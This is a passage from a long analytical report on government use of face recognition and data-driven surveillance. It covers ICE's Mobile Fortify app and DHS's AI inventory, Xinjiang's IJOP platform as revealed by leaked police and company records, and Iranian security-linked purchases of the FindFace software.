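The rest of the inventory is harder to rely on, because DHS decides for itself which uses are high-impact. FedScoop counted 51 active uses that DHS classed as high-impact, 108 that it did not, and 46 that the memo presumes are high-impact but DHS decided were not. One of the 46 is ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir that extracts information from records for deportation officers. DHS reasoned that ELITE produces only standardised address data, but outsiders have little to check that claim against.

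Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* found that more than 80% of the inventory's risk-management fields were empty. This is less serious than it sounds because the memo requires these safeguards only for high-impact uses, and DHS had placed about three-quarters of its active uses outside that category. Whether DHS classified those uses correctly matters more than the empty fields.

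### Misidentifications

The best-documented error comes from a CBP official's testimony, which 404 Media obtained for *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. During an immigration raid in Oregon, officers scanned a detained woman's face and the app returned two different names, both wrong. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of harms involving AI, dates the incident to about October 2025. Even without knowing who the woman was, anyone could tell that at least one name was wrong, which is hard to reconcile with ICE's word "definitive".

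The app can also fail to find anyone. Truthout's *Newly Released Footage Highlights ICE's Use of Facial Recognition Technology* describes video of agents detaining farm workers. One agent appears to scan a man's face, and another later says, "Mobile Fortify couldn't find him." In February 2026 a judge ruled that these warrantless arrests were unlawful and barred agents in Oregon from arresting people without warrants. The ruling was about the arrests, not the app's accuracy.

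EPIC's letter also cites the case of a US citizen who ICE said could be deported because biometrics had confirmed his identity. But the news report about him dates from April 2025, before Mobile Fortify went live, so the case is evidence of ICE's faith in biometrics, not of a fault in this app.

One confirmed misidentification is not enough to estimate the app's error rate. WIRED reported in February 2026 that ICE had used the app 100,000 times, a figure from a lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago rather than from DHS records. An estimate would also require the number of matches that officers later found to be mistaken. ICE's unfinished tasks in January included the monitoring that could produce that number.

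### The government's defence

ICE's stated reason for the app is that officers in the field often have little information about the person in front of them and must search several separate systems to find more. According to the inventory, Mobile Fortify speeds up this search and helps with investigations and protecting victims as well as deportations. A correct match could also spare a legal resident who isn't carrying papers a trip to a detention centre.

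DHS can add, apparently correctly, that its privacy officers reviewed the app before launch, that the app had its standard authorisation to operate, and that the budget office's deadline was still months away. But the review was thin. WIRED, quoted at length by Techdirt, reported that DHS approved the app after dismantling its centralised privacy reviews and quietly removing department-wide limits on face recognition. A 2023 DHS directive had barred officers from using face recognition as the sole basis for enforcement, and in November 2025 EPIC asked whether the directive was still in force.

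When 404 Media asked about the scanning in October 2025, DHS replied that it was "not going to confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods". Three months later, it published a description of what the app does, how it works and who supplies it. The case for its earlier refusal is therefore weak, though secrecy can be justified when disclosure would help people evade an investigation.

### After the deadline

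Nobody outside the executive branch stopped the app while the assessment was pending. In September 2025, nine Democratic senators urged ICE to stop using it. In January 2026, senators Mark Warner and Tim Kaine asked the DHS inspector general to investigate the department's surveillance purchases, MeriTalk reported. As members of the minority party, the senators had little power to compel answers.

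From 3 April 2026 the memo required agencies to stop using any high-impact system without the minimum safeguards, but DHS did not publish an updated inventory until July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had generally filled in the risk sections by then, and does not list Mobile Fortify among the entries DHS downgraded or retired. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, asked what had been happening to the unfinished systems between April and July. Some entries contained less information than before. ICE moved a licence-plate tool back to "pilot", a status that can exempt a system from the safeguards, and deleted its safeguard fields.

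Meanwhile, face recognition was spreading to local police. In November 2025, CBP released a separate app, Mobile Identify, for officers who enforce immigration law under agreements with ICE. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) used a records request to show that ICE planned to give possibly more than a thousand agencies an app that checks immigration status by face. Biometric Update thought this app was probably Mobile Fortify under another name. Two weeks after Cox's report, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reported that some forces already had it.

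The inspector general published findings on face recognition in October 2026, but they concerned airport screening. The audit found that the Transportation Security Administration was not properly protecting passengers' face data, as Cope and Ladun (2026) describe in *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding*.

The lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago, which challenged the wider immigration campaign in the Chicago area, has not produced a ruling on the app either. On 30 November 2026 Judge Sara Ellis dismissed it because the state and city had not shown standing to sue, according to Focal News' *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026). Many of the agents had left Illinois before the suit began. Ellis gave the state and city until 1 February to refile and advised them to challenge only policies that agents are actively enforcing.

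## What did leaked police records show about AI in Xinjiang?

DHS kept Mobile Fortify out of its public inventory for eight months, but readers could compare that inventory with the leaked emails. Police in Xinjiang, a region in far western China, built a much larger system and had no duty to disclose it. This system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), gathers data on residents and lists people for officials to investigate. During the crackdown of 2017 and 2018, officials sent many of those people to detention camps. Outsiders learned how IJOP works from procurement notices, a copy of a police app, witnesses, and several leaks of police and company files.

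Xinjiang is home to nearly 11 million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim, Turkic-speaking people, and to Kazakhs and other minorities. According to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), riots in the regional capital, Ürümqi, killed nearly 200 people in 2009, most of them from China's Han majority, and Uyghur attackers killed dozens more in Chinese cities starting in 2013. The government began a "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism in 2014. By 2019, credible estimates put the number of people in the region's camps at up to a million. The government calls the camps vocational training centres and credits them with ending terrorist attacks.

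### How the platform works

Human Rights Watch's *China* (2018) was the first public account of IJOP, and it didn't depend on a leak. It drew on official reports, interviews, and procurement notices for the platform that regional police had been posting since August 2016. The notices listed data sources including cameras in streets, shops and schools, some with face recognition. Other devices pick up the identifying codes of nearby phones and computers, and checkpoints read number plates and ID cards. IJOP also uses bank, health, family planning and legal records that the state already held.

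Officials also collect data for IJOP by visiting people at home, in some cases every day. A businessman showed Human Rights Watch a form he had to fill in for IJOP in 2017. It asked how often he prayed, whether he had been to any of 26 "sensitive" countries and whether he was Uyghur.

The notices contained no explanation of why the platform flagged someone. In early 2018 Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officers use to receive orders from IJOP, and it hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse-engineer it. They had no password and never connected to the police servers, so they saw the app's forms and code but no real cases. Someone who knew the app recognised it from screenshots.

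Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) concluded that much of the system appears to run on simple conditional rules. For example, drivers in Xinjiang must swipe their ID cards to buy petrol. If the name on the card does not match the car's registered owner, the system alerts an officer, who must find out why, pick a reason from a menu and record whether the case is suspicious. Unusually high electricity use also prompts a visit from an officer, and the menu of reasons for it includes new appliances, building work, farming and "no explanation", which the app treats as suspicious.

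Officers could also receive an order because a phone had dropped off the network, someone had stayed abroad too long, or a person's relative had got a new phone number. The app listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. Some conditions named religious acts, such as preaching the Quran without permission, but most could apply to anyone in the region.

At some checkpoints, equipment recognises people on a watch list by their ID card, phone or face. The app's code allows three responses: collect information, hold the person for questioning, or arrest them immediately. In other cases, officials decide whether to detain a flagged person after considering what else they know, including the person's conduct at political study meetings. China's constitution requires a prosecutor or a court to approve every arrest, but Human Rights Watch found no sign that either took part.

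The software proposed names and officials chose whom to detain. In Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020), an official who had worked with IJOP described how unreliable that human check was. Arrest quotas led officials to detain people who drank, argued with neighbours or seemed lazy, and to accuse them of extremism. Later, officials worn out by the number of checks asked people leading questions ("you were working the fields?") and recorded that all was well, so careless checking could also spare people from detention.

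### One week in June 2017

In November 2019 ICIJ and 17 media partners published the China Cables, a leak of classified documents from Xinjiang. The main document was a manual for running the camps, with instructions on preventing escapes and double-locking dormitory doors. The leak also contained four short June 2017 bulletins on IJOP, which Zhu Hailun, the region's top security official, had sent to local officials with handwritten orders to act on them. Human Rights Watch had shown what officers using the app were supposed to look for, and the bulletins showed what happened to the people it flagged.

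The fullest figures are in the Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017). From 19 to 25 June, the platform gave officials in four southern prefectures the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons". After checking them, officials sent 15,683 to "education and training", the official term for the camps, and criminally detained 706, together 67% of those flagged. They sent about 22 people to camps without criminal process for each person they criminally detained. They put another 2,096 under surveillance and listed 5,508 as "temporarily unable to be detained".

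| Prefecture | People flagged | Sent to "education and training" | Criminally detained | Share confined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kashgar | 16,354 | 11,165 | None listed | 68% |
| Hotan | 3,282 | 2,475 | 542 | 92% |
| Kezhou | 2,596 | 737 | 85 | 32% |
| Aksu | 2,380 | 1,306 | 79 | 58% |

The prefecture figures add up to 24,612, which is 200 more than the stated total, and the listed outcomes leave 419 people unaccounted for. One list in the English translation also names Kashgar twice. These discrepancies are too small to change the finding that officials confined about two in three of the people flagged. The shares for Kezhou and Aksu are rougher than the others because the outcomes listed there fall well short of the number of people flagged.

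Even so, officials in Hotan prefecture confined nine in ten of the people the platform named, while officials in Kezhou confined fewer than one in three. The flagged people may have differed between prefectures, but a gap this wide suggests that quotas, available space or the zeal of local officials mattered a great deal.

*China Cables*, a report by ICIJ partner The Irish Times, interpreted the figures to mean that officials thought almost everyone flagged deserved detention. The share does reach about 90% if it includes the 5,508 people whom officials were "temporarily unable" to detain. But the bulletin also lists problems officials had checking names. Some people had moved away, some phones were registered to the wrong person, and some ID cards belonged to people who had died. Public officials and students were "difficult to handle". So the 5,508 probably included people whom officials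 could not find or identify and had not yet assessed as dangerous or not.

The figures cannot show how many flags were wrong. Measuring that would require following up the flagged people and counting how many had planned or committed violence, and the bulletin includes no such test. A high rate of confinement doesn't measure accuracy, because officials with quotas have a reason to confirm the flags they receive. Zhu's command complained of "mediocre handling" and told officials to try harder with the difficult cases, which it called "risks within risks".

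The bulletin also leaves out how many people the platform screened that week, how many people police detained whom the platform had not flagged, and how long anyone stayed in a camp. It covers one week in four prefectures at the height of the campaign, so a yearly total for the region based on its figures would be guesswork.

The other bulletins show how broad the searches were. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2017) describes how the platform searched 1,869,310 Uyghur users of the file-sharing app Zapya (Kuai Ya in Chinese). It singled out 40,557 of them, about 2%, who also had other "harmful tags", such as a link to an unauthorised imam. Local officials had to investigate each person and report within three days, and send anyone they could not clear of suspicion to "concentrated training". ICIJ wrote that the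 system flagged hundreds of thousands of people merely for using certain apps, but this bulletin supports a narrower claim, since using Zapya was not enough to put someone among the 40,557.

The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) lists at least 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account three or more times with the same ID card. The committee's *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017) counts 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and then applied for Chinese visas. A clerk with access to the right databases could have produced both lists with a simple search.

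China's embassy in London called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news" and said that no such orders existed. In the reply that ICIJ quoted, it did not dispute particular figures. ICIJ had asked linguists and other experts to examine the documents. One of them, James Mulvenon, a specialist in authenticating classified Chinese papers, said they matched every classified template he had seen. A skilled forger could copy a template, but later leaks were stronger evidence against forgery because they came from different offices and described the same platform, vocabulary and treatment of flagged people.

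### The reasons for a flag

One of those leaks, the Aksu List, was a spreadsheet of more than 2,000 people from Aksu prefecture, all apparently Uyghurs, whom officials had detained after IJOP flagged them. Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster, received it from an anonymous source and passed it to Human Rights Watch. The list gives a reason for each detention, usually in a sentence or two. The reasons include studying the Quran, travelling to another city, repeatedly switching off a phone, having too many children, and being "generally untrustworthy".

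Officials gave "terrorism" or "extremism" as the reason in about 10% of the cases, but did not accuse anyone in this group of committing, supporting or planning violence. About four in five were in the group because they were related to someone the authorities had linked to extremism or extremist material.

Human Rights Watch checked the list against independent sources. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 names as close relatives. Of nearly 200 ID numbers, two also appeared on a public court blacklist, a match rate similar to that of an earlier leaked list. Researchers found 14 of the 27 Chinese phone numbers on the messaging service WeChat, mostly with profiles that pointed to Uyghurs from Aksu. They also rang a foreign number in the entry for a woman they call Ms T, whom IJOP had flagged for "links to sensitive countries", and her sister answered. These checks are stronger evidence than a match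 with a template, because a forger would have had to know which families had a missing relative.

The entry for Ms T also shows why an accuracy test would not have exposed the main problem. The list records four calls from her sister's number in March 2017, with their length in seconds, and this data appears to have been correct. Officials detained Ms T because the authorities had decided that calls from abroad were suspicious.

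### Inside the Ürümqi police

The Intercept's *Revealed* (2021) drew on a police database of 52 gigabytes and nearly 250 million rows, most of it from Ürümqi. The database came from a reporting tool made by the Chinese company Landasoft. Specialists on the region, including the anthropologist Darren Byler, read parts of it for The Intercept, which published some of the documents so that others could examine them. Landasoft and China's foreign ministry did not reply to The Intercept's questions.

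The database also documented routine policing, including many checks that found nothing. In one week of April 2018, police in a precinct of about 30,000 people inspected 2,057 phones with a device known as the "anti-terrorism sword" and ran face recognition on 935 people. They reported "No suspects." Some residents had switched to older phones to avoid the inspections, and police worried that stopping people three times in one night was turning the public against them.

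Some records follow a single IJOP order from start to finish. One precinct received an order to investigate a WeChat group that had offered free travel to relatives of detainees. Police brought in one man, who had never heard of the group, and wrote that they had no suspicion of him. They still sent his phone to an internet police unit and had a local official watch his household, apparently because of his sister's religious activities. In another case, police investigated a woman because a school friend had gone to study at Stanford University, then cleared her. A flag did not always lead to detention, but police could keep watching someone they had cleared.

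The database also contains some of the best evidence on face recognition. An image of a police phone shows five possible matches for one face, with the top match rated 95.58% likely to be correct. The accompanying instruction was to arrest the person immediately if the match was right and otherwise to collect information. The records don't show how often such matches were wrong. A former Xinjiang police officer later said he had found, by checking ID cards, that cameras often misidentified people.

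The Landasoft tool's code has a marker that groups Uyghurs with terrorists and former convicts, but no equivalent marker for Han Chinese. This counts against the Xinjiang government's claim that its surveillance does not target any particular ethnic group.

The Xinjiang Police Files, which followed in 2022, added more about the camps than about the software. According to Mind Matters (2022), a news and commentary site, an anonymous hacker took the files from police servers in mostly minority areas and sent them to Adrian Zenz, a researcher on Xinjiang, who shared them with 14 media organisations. The files included the first photographs from inside the camps that news organisations had obtained without official permission. ICIJ said the pictures showed heavily militarised places, whereas the embassy's 2019 statement had described trainees who enjoyed full personal freedom and went home regularly.

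### The software company's emails

In September 2025 the Associated Press (AP) published an investigation that drew on more than 20,000 internal Landasoft emails and a large company database. Kang (2025) explains in *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role* that the AP's reporters obtained them through an intermediary, searched the phone numbers they contained, and compared the contents with public information and Chinese corporate records. Three outside experts judged a separate set of classified documents authentic, but those came from a defence contractor, not Landasoft. The AP's emails and The Intercept's database are not fully independent of each other, since both came from Landasoft or its software.

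Landasoft had been a reseller of i2, a program from the American company IBM that helps police find connections in data. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025) reports that Landasoft then copied i2 to make its own product, which powered IJOP. In one email, a project manager wrote that the platform was "developed based on i2". Human Rights Watch had named a different supplier based on the procurement notices, a subsidiary of the state-owned military contractor China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC). Both accounts could be true if Landasoft supplied the analysis software for a platform that CETC's subsidiary built. It is unclear which company, if either, wrote the rules for flagging people.

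The AP also had a copy of Landasoft's software and interviewed 16 former police officers, officials and engineers from Xinjiang. The software compiled a file on each person and attached tags such as "went on pilgrimage" or "studied abroad". Administrators then questioned people, worked out risk scores and decided whom to detain. Scores often started at 100, and people lost points for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55, or being Uyghur.

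In the emails, engineers rushed to fix a software bug so that police could release hundreds of people the system had classed as high-risk. This is the closest any of the leaks comes to a count of mistaken flags, and it covers only one fault that the company noticed. Nureli Abliz, a former engineer for the Xinjiang government, said that officers were told "computers cannot lie" and often followed the software's orders out of fear. Parida Qabylqai, a pharmacist at a military hospital, visited her parents in Kazakhstan and later appeared on the IJOP list. Her boss thought it was a mistake until he checked the system, and police then took her to a camp.

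### How much of it was AI?

The leaked records describe a cruder system than the grand claims of Mulvenon and a CETC engineer suggest. Mulvenon described IJOP to ICIJ as a "cybernetic brain" that substitutes artificial intelligence for human judgement. The engineer wrote in a blog post, quoted by The New York Times, that CETC's policing platform would "apply the ideas of military cyber systems to civilian public security". But the app mostly followed fixed conditions, the bulletins contain lists that a database search could produce, and administrators worked out the risk scores. Human Rights Watch couldn't establish whether the central system used more advanced methods.

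AI probably had a larger role in collecting data, where cameras matched faces and number plates automatically. Byler thought the Ürümqi documents showed growing use of machine learning, particularly for faces, with more orders from IJOP in 2018 and 2019. On the available evidence, IJOP needed less AI to decide whom to flag than press accounts often suggested, but it relied partly on AI to follow millions of people.

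### Who could have checked it

No independent audit of IJOP is known to have taken place inside China. When Human Rights Watch examined the rules in 2018 and 2019, police did not need a court order for surveillance and did not have to report it to other government agencies or the public. Residents had no formal way to learn what IJOP held about them or to correct it. Human Rights Watch wrote to CETC and the company that made the app, but neither had replied when it published. The UN human rights office and UN experts had asked for access to Xinjiang by 2019. Even with access, they would have needed the platform's records to find what the leaks revealed, because a site visit would not show them database queries.

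Foreign governments had some control over the equipment. The United States banned exports of policing gear to China after the Tiananmen massacre of 1989, but experts told the AP that the ban did not account for newer technology or for general-purpose products that police can also use. Raj Bhala, a trade law specialist at the University of Kansas, said the AP's examples fell in a legal "gray area" and stressed that any violations were only possible. American sales slowed considerably from 2019, after Washington imposed sanctions over Xinjiang. In October 2025, AP News' *US government allowed and even helped US firms sell tech* (2025) reported on Washington's own role in the sales. Export licences depend on the product and the buyer, and the officials who issue them do not examine how police choose whom to detain.

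In replies to the AP, IBM, Dell, Cisco, Intel, Thermo Fisher and Amazon Web Services said that they followed export controls. IBM said that it had cut ties with Landasoft in 2014, had banned sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015, and had no record that i2 was ever sold to Xinjiang's police. The leaked emails and marketing posts indicate that Chinese resellers sold i2 to police there. IBM's statement could still be accurate, because its records might not cover resellers' sales. Similarly, American police chiefs did not know about their officers' free trials of Clearview.

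Amazon Web Services said that Landasoft had briefly used very limited cloud services, but had not used them for the software in the Xinjiang crackdown. Microsoft said that it had deleted any Landasoft data and that Landasoft had signed up through a self-service portal, which Microsoft closed in 2021. Nvidia said that it does not make surveillance systems or work with police in China. Oracle did not comment on the record, and HP did not reply.

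### What is known of the system now

The leaked police records mostly describe the years from 2016 to 2019, and the camps changed after that. Days after the China Cables appeared, the authorities announced that all "trainees" had graduated. According to ICIJ, the political scientist Jan Švec argues in *Modern China* that exposure by journalists and researchers helped push Beijing to close part of the camp system. Švec also thinks the threat of sanctions and a belief that the danger had passed may have contributed. ICIJ has an interest in this finding because it published the cables, but Švec's timeline shows Chinese officials reacting directly to the leaks.

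Detention continued after camps closed. CECC (2020), the report of a US congressional commission on China, described a possible shift towards formal prison terms, and Human Rights Watch estimated that nearly half a million Uyghurs and other Turkic people were still in prison in mid-2022. In August 2024 the UN's human rights chief reported that many problematic laws and policies remained in force in Xinjiang.

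More recent evidence comes from government project approvals and contracts, which show what officials bought but not whom they flagged. In *Hardwired Repression*, Kondi (2026) searched for references to data centres in about 420,000 projects that authorities in Xinjiang had approved. An October 2024 contract for a vocational school in Yanqi county specifies 15 face recognition terminals from Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker that had earlier commissioned a review of its Xinjiang contracts. The terminals control access to the canteen and other buildings, and they send an alert with a photograph when a student breaks curfew. The contract also calls for ordinary Nvidia graphics cards, which fall below the performance threshold for US export controls.

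IJOP itself is harder to trace. By 2019, its data already had other uses, including vetting applicants for police jobs and choosing workers for transfer to factories elsewhere in China. A procurement document from January 2020 shows CETC building a system of the same name in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, where many of China's Hui Muslims live. Both Kondi and Campaign for Uyghurs (2026), an advocacy group, describe IJOP as still operating in Xinjiang. Neither cites a recent leak from inside it, so outsiders do not know whether it still uses its 2017 rules or how many people it flags each week.

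## What did leaked contracts show about face recognition in Iran?

*Eyes of Iran* (Abdelilah and Métézeau, 2026) reported that Iranian companies tied to the security services had obtained FindFace, a face recognition program made by the Russian company NtechLab. The two journalists, who work for Forbidden Stories, published the investigation on 3 March 2026 with Le Monde, Der Spiegel and four other news organisations, using files leaked from Russian and Iranian companies. Unlike the leaked police files from Xinjiang, which recorded what officials did with the people a system flagged, the leaked files on Iran are mostly company papers. They show much more about who bought face recognition software than about whom it identified.

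Iranian law requires women to wear a hijab, a head covering, in public. In September 2022, a young woman named Mahsa Amini died after the morality police arrested her for allegedly breaking that rule, and security forces killed hundreds of people in the protests that followed. In January 2026, security forces put down another wave of protests, which had begun over the cost of living. Abdelilah and Métézeau cite early estimates of more than 30,000 dead. Iranians thinking of protesting again had good reason to ask whether a street camera could identify them.

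### How the software reached Iran

FindFace began as a phone app for photographing strangers and finding them on social media. People soon used it to harass Russian sex workers, according to Biometric Update's *Iran's authorities using NtechLab's live facial recognition to crush dissent*. NtechLab later sold the technology for use with security cameras and promoted it during the 2018 World Cup in Russia.

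In August 2019 NtechLab's chief executive signed a document authorising an Iranian start-up, Rasad Intelligent Technologies (Rasadco), as a "systems integration partner". About two years later another company, Kama, took over from Rasadco after a merger. According to information the reporters saw, Kama is run by a member of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force that answers directly to Iran's Supreme Leader and led the crackdown on the recent protests.

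Kama sold licences to a company called BPO. It is slightly puzzling that Kama was already the seller in a November 2020 contract, before the reported takeover, but the two firms may have been working together by then. Abdelilah and Métézeau call BPO a shell company that the state uses to hide purchases. "Front" may be a better word, since BPO's website describes the company as one of Iran's largest suppliers of electronics and IT equipment.

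An August 2021 contract carries the stamps of two buyers, BPO and Samaneh Gostar Amin, with the same signature for both. Samaneh Gostar Amin had held shares in a subsidiary of Zaeem Technology Development Company, which supplied IT services to the Guards, the Ministry of Defence and the Ministry of Intelligence. The contract itself therefore connects the software to the security agencies only through a chain of companies.

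An Iranian who knows the security and technology sectors well, whom the reporters call Ali, said that these buyers avoid public tenders and approach a chosen company directly. Searching procurement notices, which is how researchers first learned of Xinjiang's police platform, would so probably not have revealed these purchases.

### What the licences allowed

| Buyer | Date | Price at the time | What the buyer got |
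|---|---|---|---|
| BPO | November 2020 | 4 billion rials (about €80,000) | Searches of recorded photos and video against 100 million faces |
| BPO and Samaneh Gostar Amin | August 2021 | Nearly 9 billion rials (about €180,000) | Live identification on 200 cameras, with a database of 300 million "events" |
| City of Mashhad | Not stated | 3 billion rials (about €65,000) | Face recognition software |
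| Sharif University of Technology, Tehran | 2020 (two contracts) | Not stated | Software for "surveillance" |

The BPO and Mashhad licences have no end date. Sharif University told the seller it was "delighted" with the service.

Iran has about 90 million people, so a database with capacity for 100 million faces could hold everyone in the country. But the contract doesn't show whose photographs the buyer loaded. To identify a stranger, the software needs a photo of that person already linked to a name, such as one from an ID card.

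The 200 cameras in the 2021 contract could cover some busy stations and squares, but not a city the size of Tehran. The database is large, however. The software records an "event" each time it detects a face. If each camera recorded 10,000 faces a day, the 200 cameras would take 150 days to produce 300 million events, which would leave months of people's movements to search.

Nima Fatemi, an Iranian cybersecurity researcher who runs the non-profit Kandoo, read the documents and thought the search of recorded footage was especially effective. Agencies can collect camera footage and social media videos, identify the people in them later, and make arrests once the streets are calm, without needing officers at the protest.

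FindFace also has a function that NtechLab calls "interaction tracking", which the Iranian version kept. An operator can start with one face from a metro platform and compile a list of dozens of people connected to that person. Fatemi described the result as a "social map" that also includes details such as number plates. The function could draw police attention to someone who had never attended a protest, just for travelling with someone who had.

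NtechLab's promotional material claimed that FindFace could find a face among 500 million in under a second with "98% probability". If that meant that 2% of identifications were wrong, a system scanning 50,000 station passengers a day would misidentify 1,000 of them. The claim has some support, since the company's algorithms have ranked among the most accurate in tests by the US laboratory NIST. But The Insider's *Investigation finds Iran secretly acquired the Russian facial recognition system FindFace* reports specialists' warnings that such systems make mistakes with poor images, and footage of a crowd at night is often poor.

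### From purchase to use

The contracts are good evidence that Iranian companies bought the software. Evidence that it worked in Iran comes from several 2021 videos made to attract customers there. In one, passengers pass through the turnstiles of Panzdah-e Khordad metro station in Tehran, apparently unaware. The software outlines each face in green and lists it beside the picture with an estimated age, sex and emotion, and notes on glasses, masks and beards.

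The video shows FindFace processing footage from a real station. But a seller chose the footage, and the video doesn't show whether the system stayed on after the demonstration. Abdelilah and Métézeau don't mention any names on the screen, so the software may have been detecting and describing faces without identifying anyone.

Some supporting evidence comes from Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city. In December 2023 a journalist at Khorasan, a news outlet close to the government, posted a photograph of a control screen from the city's metro cameras. He wrote that the system showed everyone who passed, with their age and sex, and asked the city to explain why. The post did not name the software. FindFace is the most likely explanation, because Mashhad had bought it and the display resembles the one in the Tehran video.

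The reporters also cite an internal Kama document that they say confirms that two security agencies, apparently the Guards and the Ministry of Intelligence, used FindFace. This is the strongest evidence of official use, but the reporters describe it in one sentence and give no dates or targets.

Nobody has published direct evidence that police used FindFace against the protesters of January 2026. Fatemi reasoned that the government had to use everything it had and said, "I assume that it was operational during this period." The article introduces this view with the words "all evidence indicates", a stronger claim than the quotation supports, though it adds that nobody could check on the ground.

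Recorded Future (2026), a threat-intelligence company, judged in July that the authorities "very likely" used FindFace in the crackdown, but acknowledged that the investigation did not verify this. Its assessment relies on the same article and on Fatemi, so it adds little independent support. The company also says the system began operating in Iran in August 2019, when NtechLab authorised its partner. Abdelilah and Métézeau write that the Iranian authorities bought FindFace that year, but the earliest resale contracts they describe are from 2020, and a purchase doesn't show that the system was running.

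Recorded Future saw no newly documented uses of AI against the protesters during the 88-day internet blackout that began on 8 January 2026. Because the blackout made information hard to collect, this is weak evidence of whether AI was used. Search logs, or a court file that mentioned a face match, would be much better evidence.

*Eyes of Iran* describes a case in which readers could easily overstate the role of face recognition. A bank's camera filmed a man called Mansur handing out leaflets during the 2022 protests, and security forces obtained the footage. They then went to his 13-year-old daughter Hasti's school to arrest her, and she was seriously injured while intelligence officers were pursuing her. Face recognition could have identified Mansur, but so could an officer or informant who knew him.

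### Identification without face recognition

Iranian police can also identify people without face recognition. Holistic Resilience's *Policymaking and Institutional Mapping of Surveillance and Interception on Citizens* (2025) examined a 2025 hijab enforcement campaign in Tehran, Mashhad, Shiraz and Isfahan. The authorities identified people from number plates, vehicle ownership records, mobile phone data and the civil registry, not by scanning faces.

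Much of the identification relies on two databases. Shahkar ties each SIM card to its owner's national ID number, and Hamta tracks handsets. Police can also use an IMSI-catcher, a device that imitates a phone mast and collects identifying codes from the phones around it. The databases can link these codes to the owners' names, so a protester who wears a mask but carries a registered phone is still easy to find.

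In February 2026, Biometric Update's *Iran marries surveillance infrastructure, national ID to control population* reported these findings, crediting the analysis group Raaznet. A month later, *Eyes of Iran* cast doubt on some of them. Holistic Resilience had concluded that full face recognition was "technically out of reach" for Iran and that officials were exaggerating. It looked at Chinese cameras and Iranian algorithms but did not mention NtechLab, whose software Iranian companies had been buying since 2019.

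The few institutional buyers and the 200-camera contract in the leak fit Holistic Resilience's description of a patchwork of local systems with no national network. The leak shows that Holistic Resilience misjudged the quality of the software available to Iran, but it doesn't establish that face recognition had replaced the older methods.

The Intercept's *Hacked Documents* (2022) used an earlier leak to describe SIAM, a web program that lets Iran's telecoms regulator query and control mobile phones. The files came from someone who claimed to have hacked the mobile company Ariantel. They included a Persian user manual that the regulator had emailed to the company and an English manual from a proposed deal with a Spanish contractor.

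SIAM has about 40 functions, none of which needs AI. An operator can list every phone connected to a mast, which would reveal the phones at a protest. The list includes each handset's unique number, so changing the SIM card may not hide its owner. Another command forces a phone off 3G and 4G and onto 2G, an old standard with weak encryption or none. This makes calls and texts easy to intercept and messaging apps almost useless, but to the user it looks like bad reception. Other commands produce a person's call records, list the websites they visited, or cut off their internet access.

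Like the FindFace contracts, the SIAM files describe a tool but don't mention its use against protesters. Police in Isfahan texted residents that they had been in a place of "unrest". The messages are consistent with the use of SIAM, but an IMSI-catcher could have produced the same list. Citizen Lab's *Lawful intercept* (2023) analysed the files and described what appeared to be plans for a mobile network that would connect to an interception system. TechRadar's *Be aware, someone is watching* noted that the evidence couldn't confirm that every function was in place. Gary Miller, a researcher at Citizen Lab, found it hard to believe that they weren't, because he thought the Iranian authorities "don't require something unless they use it".

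### What official sources had disclosed

In the summer of 2022, Iranian authorities announced that they would use face recognition in public places, particularly to monitor women's clothing. The announcement did not name the supplier, and outsiders could reasonably suspect a bluff. The contracts show that BPO had bought live identification software a year earlier. In March 2025, experts were still uncertain about what Iranian police could do with face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Iran rolls out AI platform prototype amid facial recognition surveillance accusations*.

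Parliament's hijab and chastity bill would also have required police to identify women using cameras and "artificial intelligence", and businesses to give police their footage. Holistic Resilience quotes these provisions and treats the bill as law, but Iran's Supreme National Security Council suspended it in December 2024, before it took effect, according to the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025). The mission also reports that officials had begun applying parts of the law anyway.

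The UN Human Rights Council created the mission in 2022 to investigate abuses connected to the protests. By March 2025 it had collected over 38,000 items of evidence and interviewed 287 victims, witnesses and others. It reported that the state had used drones to check whether women were wearing the hijab. It also obtained a copy of Nazer, an app that police and approved members of the public use to report women in vehicles. The user enters the number plate, place and time, and the vehicle's owner receives a text message threatening to impound it.

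The mission gave one new example of face recognition, software "reportedly" installed in April 2024 at the gates of Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran. It did not name a supplier. Sharif University, also in Tehran, had bought FindFace four years earlier.

The mission was the closest thing Iran had to an outside audit, but it depended on a government that would not cooperate. Iran had answered five of the mission's 36 requests for information, without supplying the underlying records. Iran's *Clarification Note* dismissed the mission's 2025 reports as "An Engineered Arrangement of Claims for Pre-Ordered Conclusions".

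The following year went little better, according to the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026). Iran still refused to let the investigators in and had answered 12 of 44 letters. A UN hiring freeze left the mission with about a fifth of its staff for several months. The mission also protested to Iran about a written threat against its members, which Iranian diplomats attributed to a difference in "cultural perceptions". The investigation period ended on 18 February 2026, 13 days before the FindFace story appeared.

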